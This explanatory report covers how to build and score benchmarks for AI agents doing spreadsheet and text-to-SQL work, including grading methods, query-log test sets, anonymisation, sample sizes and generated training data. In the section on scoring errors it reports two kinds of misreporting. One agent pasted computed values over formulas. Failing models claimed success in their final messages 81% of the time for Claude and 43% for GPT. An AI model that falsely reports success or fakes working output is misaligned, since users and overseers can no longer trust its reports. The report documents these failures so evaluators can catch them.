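| MBABench | Competition and training cases | Weighted rubric | 72.6 of 100 on harder cases, Codex |
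| GDP.xlsx | Public data, or modelled on working files | Every rubric criterion met | 38.3%, Gemini 4 Argon |

The percentages are similar only by coincidence, since the benchmarks used different tasks, rules and model generations. Gemini 3.1 Pro, third on the SpreadsheetBench 2 leaderboard, scored 28 points below Gemini 4 Argon on GDP.xlsx, so current models would probably score much higher on SpreadsheetBench 2 than models did in March.

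The software around a model also affects its results. Uniyal and colleagues ran Claude Opus 4.6 on the same tasks in different ways, and it completed 18.7% of them using a common Python library and 33.7% using Excel's macro language. Yen and colleagues found that the add-ins Claude for Excel and ChatGPT for Excel produced worse workbooks than Claude's ordinary web version. A buyer should therefore test the product itself rather than rely on a score for the model inside it.

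### Working backwards from finished workbooks

Writing a task by hand took the SpreadsheetBench 2 and Finch teams between four and five hours of expert time on average. In August 2026, Uniyal and colleagues at Microsoft published a cheaper method, which they call a workbook time machine:

1. Take a finished workbook and strip out its formulas, charts, pivot tables and conditional formatting, leaving the raw data.
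2. Work out which objects depend on which, and so the orders in which the author could have added them.
3. Choose an earlier and a later state of the workbook as the start and the answer.
4. Have a language model write an instruction for getting from one to the other, in a detailed, a medium and a short version.

Suppose a sheet lists people's ages, heights and weights, and the task is to add a column for body mass index (BMI) and a chart of BMI against age. The chart uses the BMI column, so the agent must add the column first. The detailed instruction gives the formula, the cells and the chart's labels. The short one is "Create a scatter chart in Sheet1 using Age and BMI data", so the agent has to realise that the BMI column doesn't exist yet.

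The method produced 2,977 tasks from Enron and FUSE, each with three instructions, and took under seven minutes of computing per workbook on average. The team chose 150 of the tasks for a benchmark. With the short instructions, the best configuration reproduced every graded part of the answer in 33.7% of tasks. Models did worst on pivot tables, where none earned more than 10% of the available credit.

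The method keeps the odd layouts of real workbooks and lets evaluators test vague and precise requests for the same job. A company could also run it on its own files without showing them to outside annotators, as long as the language model that writes the instructions runs somewhere the company trusts.

Tasks made by removing objects from existing workbooks lack some advantages of expert-written tasks. Nobody solves each task independently, as reviewers did for SpreadsheetBench 2, so a mistake in the original workbook becomes the gold answer. The instruction is a guess at what the workbook's author wanted, since no record of the real request exists. Three of the researchers rated 75 instructions and gave the short ones 3.31 out of 5 for sounding human. The method also covers only objects that can be removed and rebuilt, which excludes cleaning data, entering figures from a report and finding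 an error in last month's forecast.

Accepting only one right answer can also cause usable output to be marked wrong. Among failed runs on short instructions with the Python library, the object was missing or the wrong shape in 62%, in the wrong place in 26%, and in the right form with wrong values in 12%. Some of the misplaced objects may have been acceptable, since a user who asks for a total without saying where to put it would be unlikely to reject one placed two rows below its position in the original Enron spreadsheet.

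### Errors that each scoring method misses

Grading a spreadsheet by matching its cells to the correct values is easy and repeatable. SpreadsheetBench 2 uses two such scores. The first is the share of the cells needing change that end up with the right value. The second gives credit only if every cell in the workbook is right, including those the agent should have left alone. On financial models, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 89.7% on the first and 34% on the second.

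The lenient score can hide errors that a user would notice. In one debugging task, the agent identified three places where a spreadsheet counted the same amount twice but fixed only two. It got 89.7% of the required cells right, but one cell showed 1,259.34 instead of 1,094.14, about 15% too high. The strict score catches this error and also unwanted changes elsewhere in the spreadsheet, as when an agent asked to correct font colours changed a value from −0.3 to 0.3.

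Strict matching can reject defensible work, though. In another task, the agent computed a debt-to-equity ratio of 0.4591 using both short-term and long-term borrowing, while the answer key had 0.2265 because it counted only long-term borrowing. Analysts use both definitions, and a neighbouring ratio in the workbook included short-term debt, so some users would accept the agent's answer.

Comparing displayed values also doesn't distinguish a working formula from a number pasted over it. Yen and colleagues describe an agent that filled more than a thousand rows of a trading simulation with correct results calculated elsewhere. A user who changed an assumption would find that the results didn't update. In another case, the same agent summed the wrong range of quarters, but the quarterly figures were so similar that the final answer still matched.

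Running a solution on changed inputs would expose errors that a single set of inputs can hide. SpreadsheetBench does this with three files per question, so code that fits only one file's data fails on the others. For a finished workbook, the evaluator changes a few inputs, recalculates and compares the results with those of a correct model.

The test finds only the faults that the chosen input changes expose. Suppose a sales total adds up rows 5 to 7, which hold Alice, Bob and Charlie. The total is still correct when Bob's figure changes, but it leaves out Diana when someone adds her in row 8. A useful set of changes includes a new row, a blank and a zero, because a zero in the wrong place can cause division errors in every later cell that depends on it. Changing inputs will not reveal that a formula is too long for a manager to follow, or that the agent erased the colours marking provisional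 figures.

Expert rubrics can cover readability, layout and omissions. GDP.xlsx often pairs a criterion requiring every member of a set with one forbidding anything else. In its rent example, one system left out three tenancies that qualified only because the tenant had the right to end the lease early, and the rubric caught the omission. A checklist grader that looked for a few correct tenancies might have passed the same answer.

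A rubric covers only what its author thought to include, and its pass mark can let through errors that its criteria catch. The SpreadsheetBench 2 leaderboard counts a chart as correct if it meets more than 70% of its criteria. One valuation chart has 24 criteria, 12 for formatting and 12 for data. A chart that met all the formatting criteria but only 5 of the data criteria would score 70.8% and pass, even though it would give wrong numbers to anyone using it to price a company.

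Fixed scoring programs have similar gaps. The time machine's grader does not check the colours in conditional formatting, so a spreadsheet that swaps red and green loses no marks. It also doesn't directly check whether a pivot table sums or counts values, so a table that counts invoices could earn full marks when the user wanted their total value.

**Model graders** can apply rubrics at a scale that would be impractical for people. On MBABench, the grader agreed with 92% of 408 expert judgements. But when the researchers planted errors in correct workbooks, it missed two of four colour-scheme errors and both faulty cell references that break when someone copies a formula down a column. In Finch, the grader passed 50 of Claude Sonnet 4.5's 172 workflows, 12 of which people had rejected. Dong and colleagues found that this grader sometimes missed small numerical or visual errors in large sheets.

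Human graders make different mistakes from the model grader. When they looked at a workbook on screen, they sometimes missed that the agent had replaced formulas with fixed values, which the model grader caught. Using both, so that each checks the other, is therefore better than relying on either alone.

GDP.xlsx does not grade attempts that end in an error or run past an hour. That is sensible for comparing models, but a user would count an hour's wait with no answer as a failure. Most of these benchmarks also do not assess what the agent tells the user about its work. In the Microsoft tests, Claude models that had failed almost completely still claimed success in their final message 81% of the time, compared with 43% for GPT models.

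A company testing an agent on its own workbooks can combine the methods cheaply:

1. Compare the file before and after, and list every changed cell, formula and format outside the request.
2. Change several inputs, add a row, recalculate, and compare the results with a version that an expert built.
3. Ask someone who uses the workbook every month whether they would send it on, and have them write down why not.
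4. Check the agent's closing message against the file, and record false claims of completion separately from ordinary errors.

The first two steps need little more than a script. The third takes a person perhaps ten minutes per workbook, and that person's reasons can become criteria for the next round of testing.

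## Building a test set from query logs and expert knowledge

A company that finds no public benchmark close to its own work can build a test from requests its staff have already handled. The usual source is the query log, a record that most databases can keep of every query, who ran it and when. The log contains real SQL on real tables, but it doesn't show what question each query was meant to answer or whether the query was correct, so people who know the business have to add that information.

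The work has seven steps:

1. Collect queries from the log and from the SQL behind regular reports, and collect questions from interviews.
2. Merge the duplicates.
3. Sort the rest by type of request and draw a sample of each type.
4. Have someone who knows the business write the question for each query.
5. Check each query and its result.
6. Anonymise the set if it has to leave the company.
7. Hold part of it back from everyone who builds or tunes the system.

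### From a raw log to a sample

Merging has to come before sampling because machines write much of a log. A dashboard that refreshes every hour runs its query 720 times in a 30-day month, and a random sample could consist mostly of such refreshes. The runs rarely match letter for letter, so a script first brings them to a common form:

```
SELECT SUM(amount) FROM sales WHERE region = 'North' AND month = '2026-01'
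select sum(s.amount) from sales s where s.region = 'South' and s.month = '2026-02'
-- both become
SELECT SUM(amount) FROM sales WHERE region = ? AND month = ?
```

The script should also note how many different people ran each query, which is a better guide to demand than the number of runs.

Sampling by type prevents the commonest requests from crowding out the hard ones. Suppose 70% of a company's requests are simple lookups, 25% need a join and 5% need several steps. A proportional sample of 100 contains five multi-step questions, and a score of 40% on five questions is uncertain by about 43 points either way. The company can instead take 40 lookups, 30 joins and 30 multi-step questions, and restore the true mix when it adds up the results:

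overall = 0.70 × lookups + 0.25 × joins + 0.05 × multi-step

If the system gets 95%, 70% and 40% of the three types right, its overall accuracy is 86%. That figure is uncertain by about 6 points with either sample, but the extra multi-step questions reduce the uncertainty for that type from 43 points to 18.

The AI company Anthropic (2026) tests its internal analytics agent on questions from three sources besides the query log. Its model Claude writes questions from existing dashboards, and people check them. Claude also writes questions from roadmaps and table documentation to cover topics the dashboards don't. When an employee corrects the agent in a chat, for example by telling it that it used the wrong table, the exchange becomes a candidate question. Corrections are useful because they come from real failures, but they cover only the failures that somebody noticed. Anthropic acknowledges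 that it has no robust way to catch plausible wrong answers that people use without objecting.

The fifth step uses the audit described earlier, but also accounts for answers that go out of date. A company's data change daily, so a gold answer that was right in March may be wrong in April. Anthropic ties each question to a snapshot date, or has the grader judge the agent's query instead of the resulting number. If expert time is short, it should go to the questions used for scoring. *Text-to-SQL in the Wild* took 12,023 queries from the Stack Exchange log, and people verified only the 1,714 set aside for validation and testing.

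### BEAVER

The best-known test set from private query logs is BEAVER, by Chen, Wenz and colleagues (2024), in *BEAVER*. Its first version covered two data warehouses, which are databases where an organisation gathers its records for reporting. The SQL came from user logs and reports, the team wrote the questions with the database administrators, and models of 2024 got almost none of them right. The current version has three warehouses:

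| Warehouse | What it supports | Tables | Columns |
|---|---|---|---|
| DW | A university's courses, students, libraries and buildings | 97 | 1,530 |
| NW | A research laboratory's computing cluster | 366 | 2,708 |
| SP | A residential facility's check-ins, parcels and events | 349 | 2,717 |

Security rules limited the team to one month of logs and reports, which yielded 254 usable queries. Six graduate students and six database administrators wrote the questions. At least two students and two administrators examined each question, and the team kept those that passed a majority vote. Annotators agreed about 83% of the time.

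Each question had to mention every filter in the SQL, in the same logical order, and make the expected result unambiguous. This strictly query-first collection affected how the questions were worded. For example, one question combines statistics on teaching units in a school's top ten departments with a list of large rooms in one building, and its gold query runs to more than 100 lines.

The questions do require real knowledge, though. That same question mentions the "Stata building", but the table of rooms identifies buildings only by key. A system has to consult another table, recognise the Ray and Maria Stata Center as the same place, and find its key, 32. The database also doesn't declare how rooms and courses join, and the two columns that link them have dissimilar names, FCLT_ROOM_KEY and MEET_PLACE.

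BEAVER now has 9,128 queries, but 8,874 of them are synthetic. The team removed the names and values from the real queries and kept the 594 patterns that recurred most. GPT-5.2 then filled these patterns with other tables and combined them into longer queries, which the annotators checked. The *Dataset Card for beaver-query* labels every item as real or synthetic, so evaluators can score the real ones separately.

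The best published result is 11.4%, for Claude 4.5 Sonnet with ReFoRCE, an agent that explores the columns, writes several candidate queries and chooses among them by vote. The same agent scored 10.8% with GPT-5.2, and *NIFT-SQL* (2026) still cited that figure as the state of the art in November 2026. GPT-5.2 reached 30.1% when Chen and colleagues specified which tables, join columns and filters to use and how to break up the question.

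Averaged over seven models, mostly from 2025, execution accuracy on the real and synthetic queries was as follows:

| Method | Real | Synthetic, complex SQL | Synthetic, special knowledge | Synthetic, both | All synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReFoRCE | 8.2% | 7.2% | 32.0% | 5.4% | 9.5% |
| A few worked examples | 5.8% | 5.0% | 30.8% | 3.7% | 7.6% |
| DIN-SQL | 3.3% | 2.9% | 21.4% | 2.8% | 5.1% |
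| DAIL-SQL | 3.1% | 1.7% | 15.3% | 2.1% | 3.6% |

Chen and colleagues take the similar averages and identical rankings as evidence that the synthetic queries resemble the real ones. The rankings are modest support because they cover only four methods. The averages are weaker support because they depend on how many queries of each kind the team chose to generate. Judging from the scores, about one synthetic query in eight tests special knowledge with simple SQL. If it had been one in four, ReFoRCE's synthetic average would have been about 13%. Every method also did a little worse on the real queries.

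Some of the missing 89% may be acceptable answers. *Schema-Free Text-to-SQL* (Akgül, Kapahi and Muppidi, 2026) used a version with 209 questions and classed 95 as open-ended, meaning that several different queries would be valid answers. On those 95, language-model judges gave the paper's system an average of 9.00 out of 10 for its SQL and the gold SQL 8.85. In direct comparisons, though, the judges preferred the gold query 61% of the time.

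BEAVER's method is more useful to a company than its scores, because the benchmark's warehouses belong to a university, a laboratory and a residential facility, and few companies' query logs will resemble theirs.

### What a log leaves out

How much a selection process discards is easiest to see in Gwimm and Eisenach (2026), in *Beyond the Harness*. Working at a major online retailer, they started from about 100,000 profiles of recurring queries and kept 5,176. Three filters did the cutting:

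- The query had to use a table from one area of the business.
- Only the latest version of each profile stayed.
- The query had to have run successfully within the past three years.

Each filter is sensible, and together they removed about 95% of the corpus. The third removes queries that never worked, although some of these may have been written to answer questions that somebody badly wanted answered. The corpus already had a bigger gap before filtering, because the profiles came from a system that orchestrates recurring jobs and so never included a question that a manager asked once, for one meeting.

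The log didn't contain the questions either, so Gwimm and Eisenach had a language model write them from the SQL rather than rely on analysts' out-of-date descriptions. A model can describe what a query computes but can only guess why someone ran it. Most of the queries could not run again because the test system lacked access to their tables or the earlier data they relied on. For these, the researchers compared the structure of the system's SQL with that of the original. They measured execution accuracy on only 102 queries that ran.

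ClickHouse's benchmark, whose 201 questions staff had put to an internal agent, shows the losses step by step. Brown (2026), in *The Agentic Analytics Benchmark*, gives these numbers:

| Stage | Questions left | What the stage removed |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 501 | |
| Curation | 475 | Pasted text, and questions that relied on an earlier turn |
| Schema check | 243 | Questions that the rebuilt database couldn't answer |
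| Agreement | 204 | Questions on which three AI models gave three different answers |
| Legal review | 201 | Three more questions |

The agreement stage matters most for the score. ClickHouse had no gold answers, so it asked three models to answer each question and accepted any result that at least two of them reached. It dropped the 39 questions without such a result, which are probably among the hardest or vaguest. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 76.6% on the remaining 201 questions, but would have scored 64% if the 39 had stayed in and it had failed them all. Brown acknowledges that two models can agree on a wrong answer and that nobody has measured how often they do.

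The gap between 76.6% here and 11.4% on BEAVER is partly due to newer models, but the logs also differ. ClickHouse's log contains questions that people typed to an agent, while BEAVER's contains SQL that specialists wrote for analysis and reports. A company should draw its test set from the channel that the new system will serve.

Surveys can collect questions that no log contains, but they have selection effects of their own. *EHRSQL* (2023) polled staff at a university hospital about what they would ask of patient records, and kept the questions that the database couldn't answer to test whether a system declines them. According to the *Overview of the EHRSQL 2024 Shared Task on Reliable Text-to-SQL Modeling* (2024), the poll had shown participants examples of unsuitable questions beforehand, so the only unanswerable questions in the data were those people had submitted by mistake. These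 lacked variety, and simple filters could catch most of them. The 2024 task added harder ones, such as requests for columns that don't exist.

A company can recover some of what its log omits by looking for sessions that end in failure. If someone ran six versions of a query in ten minutes, got only errors or empty results, and then stopped, they probably had a question they couldn't answer. Asking them what they wanted to know takes a few minutes, and an analyst can then work out the answer by hand or record that the data doesn't contain it.

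### Letting a model draft the questions

Writing a question for each query is the slowest step. Wenz, Bouattour and colleagues (2025), in *BenchPress*, built a tool for it after the work on BEAVER. The company uploads its queries and schema, and for each query the tool does the following:

1. It splits a nested query into simpler parts.
2. It looks up the tables involved and similar queries that people have already described.
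3. A language model writes four candidate descriptions of each part.
4. If there were several parts, the tool merges their descriptions into one.
5. A person picks, edits or rejects the candidates, and can add facts for the model to use next time.

The fifth step adds business knowledge that an outsider wouldn't have, such as that "J-term" is MIT's one-month January term, or that ACADEMIC_TERMS covers only the current term while the similar table ACADEMIC_TERMS_ALL also includes past ones. The second step can supply some of this knowledge too, since earlier queries show how colleagues use each table.

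In a test, 18 people each described the same 30 queries from BEAVER and BIRD. Six used BenchPress, six used an ordinary chatbot, and six had only the schema and the logs.

| | BenchPress | Ordinary chatbot | By hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for 30 queries | 28 minutes | 32 minutes | 184 minutes |
| Accurate descriptions, BIRD | 100% | 100% | 88% |
| Accurate descriptions, BEAVER | 86% | 66% | 60% |

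The chatbot was almost as fast as BenchPress, so nearly all the time saved comes from having any model at all. BenchPress's advantage over the chatbot is accuracy on complicated queries. With six people in each group the percentages are rough, but the 20-point gap is large. In *BENCHPRESS*, the slides for a talk on the system, Wenz, Chen and colleagues give its accuracy on BEAVER at three stages of design. It was 28.9% when the model saw only the query and its output, 41.7% with the schema and examples, and 68.0% once the tool also split queries into parts.

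Even with the tool, about one BEAVER description in seven was wrong, and participants spent under a minute on each query, so a second person should check the results. The study also measured whether descriptions were faithful to the SQL, but not whether anyone would ask the question in those words. One check had a model turn each description back into SQL and compared the result with the original. This catches omissions well, but it favors the over-complete wording that separates annotators' questions from a manager's.

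The person who ran the query can describe what they wanted in their own words before seeing any draft. A colleague can then use the tool's precise description to answer the system's clarifying questions.

### Privacy, cryptic names and held-back questions

A company testing systems for itself can often skip anonymising its data, because it can run the test on its own machines or with a model provider that its contracts already allow to see the data. The tool BenchPress stores uploaded logs and schemas on its server, so a company with confidential data should install its own copy from the public code.

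A company has to anonymise its test before sharing it with outside vendors or publishing it, and this can change how hard the test is. Akgül and colleagues describe an Amazon database where users ask about "approved time-off requests" and the tables have names like f_pto_agg. The letters "pto", a common American abbreviation for paid time off, are almost the only clue. Renaming the table t_8e107 would remove the clue, while renaming it paid_time_off_summary would make the table easy to find. A name in the same style, perhaps f_lv_agg for "leave", would keep the difficulty closer to the original.

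BEAVER avoided the problem by anonymising the values in tables and queries while leaving table and column names unchanged. ClickHouse did much the same. A program replaced email addresses, account numbers and similar identifiers with invented ones, and a model searched the text for customers' names, with instructions to remove too much rather than too little. ClickHouse also multiplied billing figures by a factor chosen for each question, which preserved the ratios between them. A final scan stopped the process if it found any recognisable identifier.

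Changing values has side effects too. If an anonymiser turned both "Stata building" and "Ray and Maria Stata Center" into "Building 7", a system would no longer have to connect a nickname with an official name. Moving all dates by 100 days can shift a sale from December to March and into a different financial year. Before release, a company can measure the total effect by running one system on the original and anonymised sets and comparing the answers question by question. If the scores differ by more than chance would explain, anonymising has changed the test.

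The last step is to keep the test set, or part of it, away from the people who tune systems. Chen and colleagues published 7,978 of BEAVER's queries and kept the other 1,150 as a private test. ClickHouse keeps its questions, answers and data private. It also added a canary string, an invented phrase that would reveal a leak if a model reproduced it. To check for memorisation, Brown gave 28 models the first 60% of a question and asked for the rest. On Spider's public development questions, the model that had memorised the most produced completions with a word similarity of 0.89 to the originals. On ClickHouse's questions, the models averaged 0.06.

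Inside a company, the risk is tuning repeatedly on the same questions. Gwimm and Eisenach chose their settings on one part of BEAVER, then tested them once on 300 held-out questions. Accuracy was lower on those 300, as they expected. A company could give two thirds of its questions to the team that builds the system, keep the rest for the purchase or launch decision, and add new questions from the log every few months.

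### How many questions

If the test questions are a random sample of the workload, the 95% margin of error on a score is roughly

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

where p is the share correct and n the number of questions. The best set-up on Sikaria's 107 company questions scored 83%, so the margin is 1.96 × √(0.83 × 0.17 / 107), or about 7 points. The true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 76% to 90%. For a score near 83%, other margins need these numbers of questions:

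| Margin | Questions needed |
|---|---|
| ±10 points | 55 |
| ±7 points | 107 |
| ±5 points | 217 |
| ±3 points | 603 |

Related questions widen the margin. If the 107 questions came in groups of five, each group about one dashboard, and a system tended to get a whole group right or wrong (a correlation of 0.3 within groups), they would give about as much information as 49 independent questions, and the margin would be 10 or 11 points. The formula also doesn't account for errors in the answer key.

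A small test set can reveal faults, but it can't certify a system. Anthropic sees diminishing returns past a few dozen questions per topic, and at first let a team launch the agent for its topic once the agent answered about 90% of them correctly. With 30 questions, that means 27 right. A system with a true accuracy of 80% would pass about one time in eight, and one with a true accuracy of exactly 90% would fail about one time in three. These error rates are tolerable for Anthropic because it expects scores near 100% and uses the test to find obvious gaps, not to predict accuracy in use.

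Comparing two systems takes more questions than scoring one, but giving both systems the same questions avoids much of the increase. Suppose system A gets 89 of 107 questions right and system B gets 80. If each had answered a different set of 107, a gap that large would arise by chance about 13% of the time between equally good systems. If both answered the same 107, the comparison depends only on the questions that exactly one of them got right. Suppose there are 13 of these, and A got 11 right and B got 2. Two equally good systems would split 13 questions that unevenly only about 2% of the time, so A is very probably better.

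Pairing helps less when the systems fail on different questions. The same nine-question gap could come from 29 disagreements, 19 for A and 10 for B, and a split like that arises by chance about 14% of the time. The number of shared questions needed is approximately

n = 7.85 × (d − g²) / g²

Here g is the true gap between the systems and d the share of questions on which exactly one is right. The constant 7.85 gives an 80% chance of detecting the gap, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. For a system that scores 83% and a weaker rival, with disagreement on 15% of questions:

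| True gap | Different questions for each system | The same questions for both |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 270 each | 110 |
| 5 points | 980 each | 460 |
| 3 points | 2,600 each | 1,300 |

Few companies will write 1,300 questions, so most will have to treat systems within three points of each other as tied and choose between them on price, speed or the kind of mistakes they make. A test needs far fewer questions when one system is much better than the other. In Akgül and colleagues' Amazon test, 35 questions were enough because two data engineers preferred one system on 70% of them and the other on 10%, with the rest tied. But only 10 of the 35 came from experts and a model wrote the others, so the result is less certain for the questions Amazon's staff ask than for those 35.

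On Gwimm and Eisenach's 300 held-out questions, adding past SQL and summary cards for each table raised the score from 6.33% to 9.00%, or from 19 correct answers to 27. They report a p-value of 0.12 and call the result directional. That p-value implies that about 26 questions were answered correctly by only one of the two versions, 17 by the version with the additions and 9 by the one without. By the formula, confirming a gap of that size would take about 950 questions, and the part of BEAVER they drew from has 5,787.

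## Extending a few labelled examples with generated data

Few companies have experts with time to write the hundreds of questions that a close comparison of systems needs. In *Can LLMs Clean Up Your Mess?*, a survey of data preparation with language models, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) say that reliable datasets stay small because expert labels are expensive, and that the cheaper labels from crowd workers vary in quality.

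Augmentation saves the experts time because they label only a small set of seed examples. A program then generates more, either by recombining parts of the seeds or by learning from them what questions or errors look like.

A company can use the generated examples to train or test a system, but testing requires much cleaner data. Suppose a program writes 1,000 questions, each with a query, and 200 of the queries don't answer their questions. A model trained on all 1,000 may still learn a good deal from the other 800, but a test built from all 1,000 would have wrong answers for a fifth of its items.

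### One astronomy query in four phases

ScienceBenchmark, the text-to-SQL benchmark with three scientific databases, uses generated questions only for training, and experts wrote its test questions. About 20 people took part, some SQL experts and the others specialists in research policy, astrophysics or cancer research. The specialists explained their databases to the SQL experts, then wrote questions based on realistic scientific problems. The SQL experts wrote the queries, and the specialists checked each query and its output. This produced 100 seed pairs and 100 separate test pairs for each database.

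Zhang and colleagues then extended the seeds by program. One of their astronomy questions is "Find all Starburst galaxies", meaning galaxies that are forming stars unusually fast. The query is short:

```
SELECT specobjid FROM specobj WHERE subclass = 'STARBURST'
```

1. Extract a template. The program parses the query into a tree and blanks out the table, the columns and the value, which leaves `SELECT [column] FROM [table] WHERE [column] = [value]`.
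2. Fill the template with other names and values from the same database. One result is `SELECT objid FROM neighbors WHERE neighbormode = 2`.
3. Translate the new query into words. GPT-3, an early large language model, writes eight candidate questions.
4. Keep the one or two candidates that most resemble all the others.

Filling a template at random produces a lot of nonsense. The program might average the ID numbers of observed objects, or count objects separately for every value of right ascension, a sky coordinate so precise that the result could run to millions of rows. The team added notes to the schema that mark which columns nobody should sum or average, which have few enough values to group by, and which make sense to subtract from each other. The notes also give columns readable names, so that "z" becomes "redshift". Specialists can improve the notes by hand, and only have to do so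 once.

For the third phase the team fine-tuned GPT-3 on 468 pairs from Spider and on the seeds. The fourth phase turns each candidate question into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and chooses the candidate y with the highest total similarity to all n candidates:

y = argmax Σᵢ cos(xᵢ, y), for i = 1 to n

Suppose there are three candidates, and the similarity is 0.9 between A and B, 0.6 between A and C, and 0.7 between B and C. The totals are 1.5 for A, 1.6 for B and 1.3 for C, so B wins.

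For the neighbours query, one candidate was "Find the center object which has nearest neighbor with neighbor mode 2". Another ended with "smaller than 2", which is wrong. The selection step cannot detect this error directly because it does not use the query. It relies on the correct reading being the most common, so if five of the eight candidates had contained "smaller than", a wrong question would probably have been selected. Even the correct candidate has the weakness of query-first collection, since "neighbor mode 2" is a column name followed by a code, and an astronomer would be unlikely to phrase a question that way.

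### What the experts found in the generated pairs

The process produced 1,306 pairs for the EU research database, 2,061 for astronomy and 1,065 for cancer research. The team checked 100 pairs from each set by hand. For comparison, it also had GPT-3 describe the 100 expert-written test queries.

| Database | Generated query makes sense | Question matches generated query | Question matches expert-written query |
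|---|---|---|---|
| EU research projects | 97% | 83% | 82% |
| Astronomy | 97% | 76% | 53% |
| Cancer research | 91% | 75% | 73% |

The check in the first column accepted a query that averaged numbers and rejected one that averaged text, so a pass doesn't mean that a scientist would want the result. The second column is more important, but its astronomy figure overstates how well GPT-3 describes the queries that astronomers need. GPT-3 described 76% of its own batch of queries correctly but only 53% of the astronomers' queries, and Zhang and colleagues attribute the lower figure mostly to the complexity of the expert queries.

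The generated queries were indeed much simpler. By Spider's four-level scale, which grades a query by its structure, 43% of the seeds for the EU research database were extra hard, against 1.5% of the pairs generated from them. These are the shares in the top two levels together:

| Database | Seeds | Generated | Expert test |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU research projects | 81% | 7% | 40% |
| Astronomy | 26% | 16% | 60% |
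| Cancer research | 33% | 0% | 47% |

Zhang and colleagues explain that filling complicated templates tends to produce queries that make no sense. Each extra slot is another chance for a bad random choice.

Using the generated pairs as a test would have inflated scores, even if every label were correct, because the pairs are easier than the expert test. A hypothetical system might get 80% of easy queries right, 60% of medium ones, 30% of hard ones and 15% of extra hard ones. It would score 50% on the expert test for the EU research database and 69% on the generated pairs for the same database.

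### Whether the extra pairs helped

The team trained three text-to-SQL systems on Spider alone, then added the seeds, the generated pairs, or both. Every score below is execution accuracy on the 100 expert test questions for that database.

| Database | System | Spider only | With seeds | With generated pairs | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU research | ValueNet | 12% | 20% | 31% | 35% |
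| | T5-Large | 16% | 20% | 30% | 29% |
| | SmBoP | 16% | 20% | 23% | 21% |
| Astronomy | ValueNet | 8% | 11% | 18% | 21% |
| | T5-Large | 5% | 6% | 12% | 15% |
| | SmBoP | 6% | 10% | 13% | 15% |
| Cancer research | ValueNet | 13% | 44% | 23% | 49% |
| | T5-Large | 11% | 35% | 27% | 56% |
| | SmBoP | 19% | 32% | 20% | 35% |

With 100 questions, a score near 30% has a margin of about nine points either way, so differences of one to three points are within sampling error. The larger pattern is fairly clear. On the first two databases, over a thousand generated pairs helped more than 100 expert ones, but on cancer research the expert pairs helped all three systems more. The program generated no hard queries for cancer research, which may be part of the reason, though the databases differ in many other ways. T5-Large gained most, rising from 11% to 56% with both kinds of data.

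These systems are outdated. Even with no examples, GPT-3.5 scored 57% on the EU research database, 29% on astronomy and 50% on cancer research, beating all but one of the trained results. Companies may still want to train small models to reduce costs or keep data on their own machines, but they should first check how well a current general model does on the same test with good documentation and old queries in its prompt.

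### Generators of 2025 and 2026

Zhang and colleagues assumed that training can tolerate partly wrong data. Newer training methods make that assumption riskier. Many text-to-SQL models now learn by reinforcement. The model writes a query, a program runs it, and the model receives a reward if the result matches the gold result. When the generated question and its gold query don't match, a query that correctly answers the question gets no reward.

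In *RingSQL*, Sterbentz, Cushing and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train four small open models (3 to 8 billion parameters) on samples of 5,000 pairs from different sources, then tested them on six benchmarks. The models averaged 67.2% without this training and about 68.5% after training on human-written pairs from Spider or BIRD. Of five generated training sets, three lowered the average from 67.2%, in the worst case to 64.4%. Another raised it by half a point, and the team's own set raised it to 69.8%.

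Their method uses 32 handwritten templates, covering types of question such as rankings and comparisons between groups. Each template has a query plan and a matching question, both with blanks. A script labels the things a database describes and their attributes, so that one template works on any database, and a program fills the blanks in the plan and the question together. The language model (GPT-4o-mini) only rephrases the finished question, whereas GPT-3 in ScienceBenchmark had to work out what a query meant.

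RingSQL's questions scored 75 out of 100 on an automatic consistency scale, against 54 for questions from a model that saw only the query and the schema. This comparison favours RingSQL because the scale used the template questions as its reference, and a reworded template question is bound to be close to the original. The training results are better evidence, but the gain was 4.7 points for one of the smallest models and only 0.5 for the 8-billion-parameter model. Five of the six benchmarks are also Spider or variants of it, and the generated pairs use Spider's own databases, so nobody yet knows how much the method would help on a company's warehouse.

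Other papers generate data for a single organisation. *SING-SQL* (Caferoğlu, Çelik and Ulusoy, 2025) builds training and evaluation pairs for one database. A survey, *Reimagining Text-to-SQL* (2026), reports that SING-SQL's small models do well on a BIRD database and on the generated evaluation sets. The BIRD result deserves more weight because the generated sets come from the same generator as the training data. The same caution applies to *Boundary-Aware NL2SQL* (2026), which mutates unambiguous pairs that follow a business's own definitions and takes its benchmark, Ent-SQL-Bench, from the resulting corpus.

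*SQLord* (2025) describes a way to avoid nonsensical queries. Its developers started with SQL that a company's programmers had already written in routine work. They trained a model on the small part that had comments, so that it could write a question for any query, and then used it to label the rest. Only the questions are generated, so the queries are real and keep their original difficulty. The resulting dataset still has the same gaps as any query log, such as missing the questions that people gave up on.

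NVIDIA's *NeMo Data Designer* (2026) directly addresses the loss of difficulty. The software first samples an industry, a SQL concept, a difficulty level, a style of wording and a type of dirty data, and a model then writes a matching request, schema with data, and query. The software also adds irrelevant tables and stores some dates as text. Validators for each SQL dialect and five model judges score the results before filtering. A model asked for a hard query may still write an easy one, so a user should grade the output as Zhang and colleagues did.

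The safest way to extend a test set is to generate new data and keep the experts' questions unchanged. *SynSQL* (2026) introduces a framework that reads a question and the schema, chooses the relevant tables, and fills a small database with rows that should separate correct queries from those that return the right answer by chance. Ten models scored 3 to 14% lower on these databases than on the fixed ones in Spider, BIRD and Spider 2.0. The framework gets the answer key by running the gold query on the new rows, so the key is right if the gold query is. The rows must still obey the real database's rules. If every order in a company's system has a customer, a generated order without one could cause a query to be marked wrong even though it would never fail in use.

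### Learning how values go wrong

The shortage of labels is worse in error detection because errors are rare. If one cell in 100 is wrong, an expert has to inspect 100 cells on average to find one error. *HoloDetect* (Heidari, McGrath and colleagues, 2019) learns how values in a table become corrupted, then corrupts more of them in the same way to create more examples.

1. Collect pairs of a correct value and the wrong value somebody recorded. In their example, the zip code 60612 appears as 6061x2.
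2. List the edits that could explain each pair. Here they are replacing 60612 with 6061x2, replacing 12 with 1x2, and inserting an x.
3. Count how often each edit occurs over all the pairs.
4. Take a value known to be correct, draw one of the edits that fit it, with probability in proportion to the counts, and apply it.

In symbols:

P(edit | value) = count(edit) / total count of all edits that fit the value

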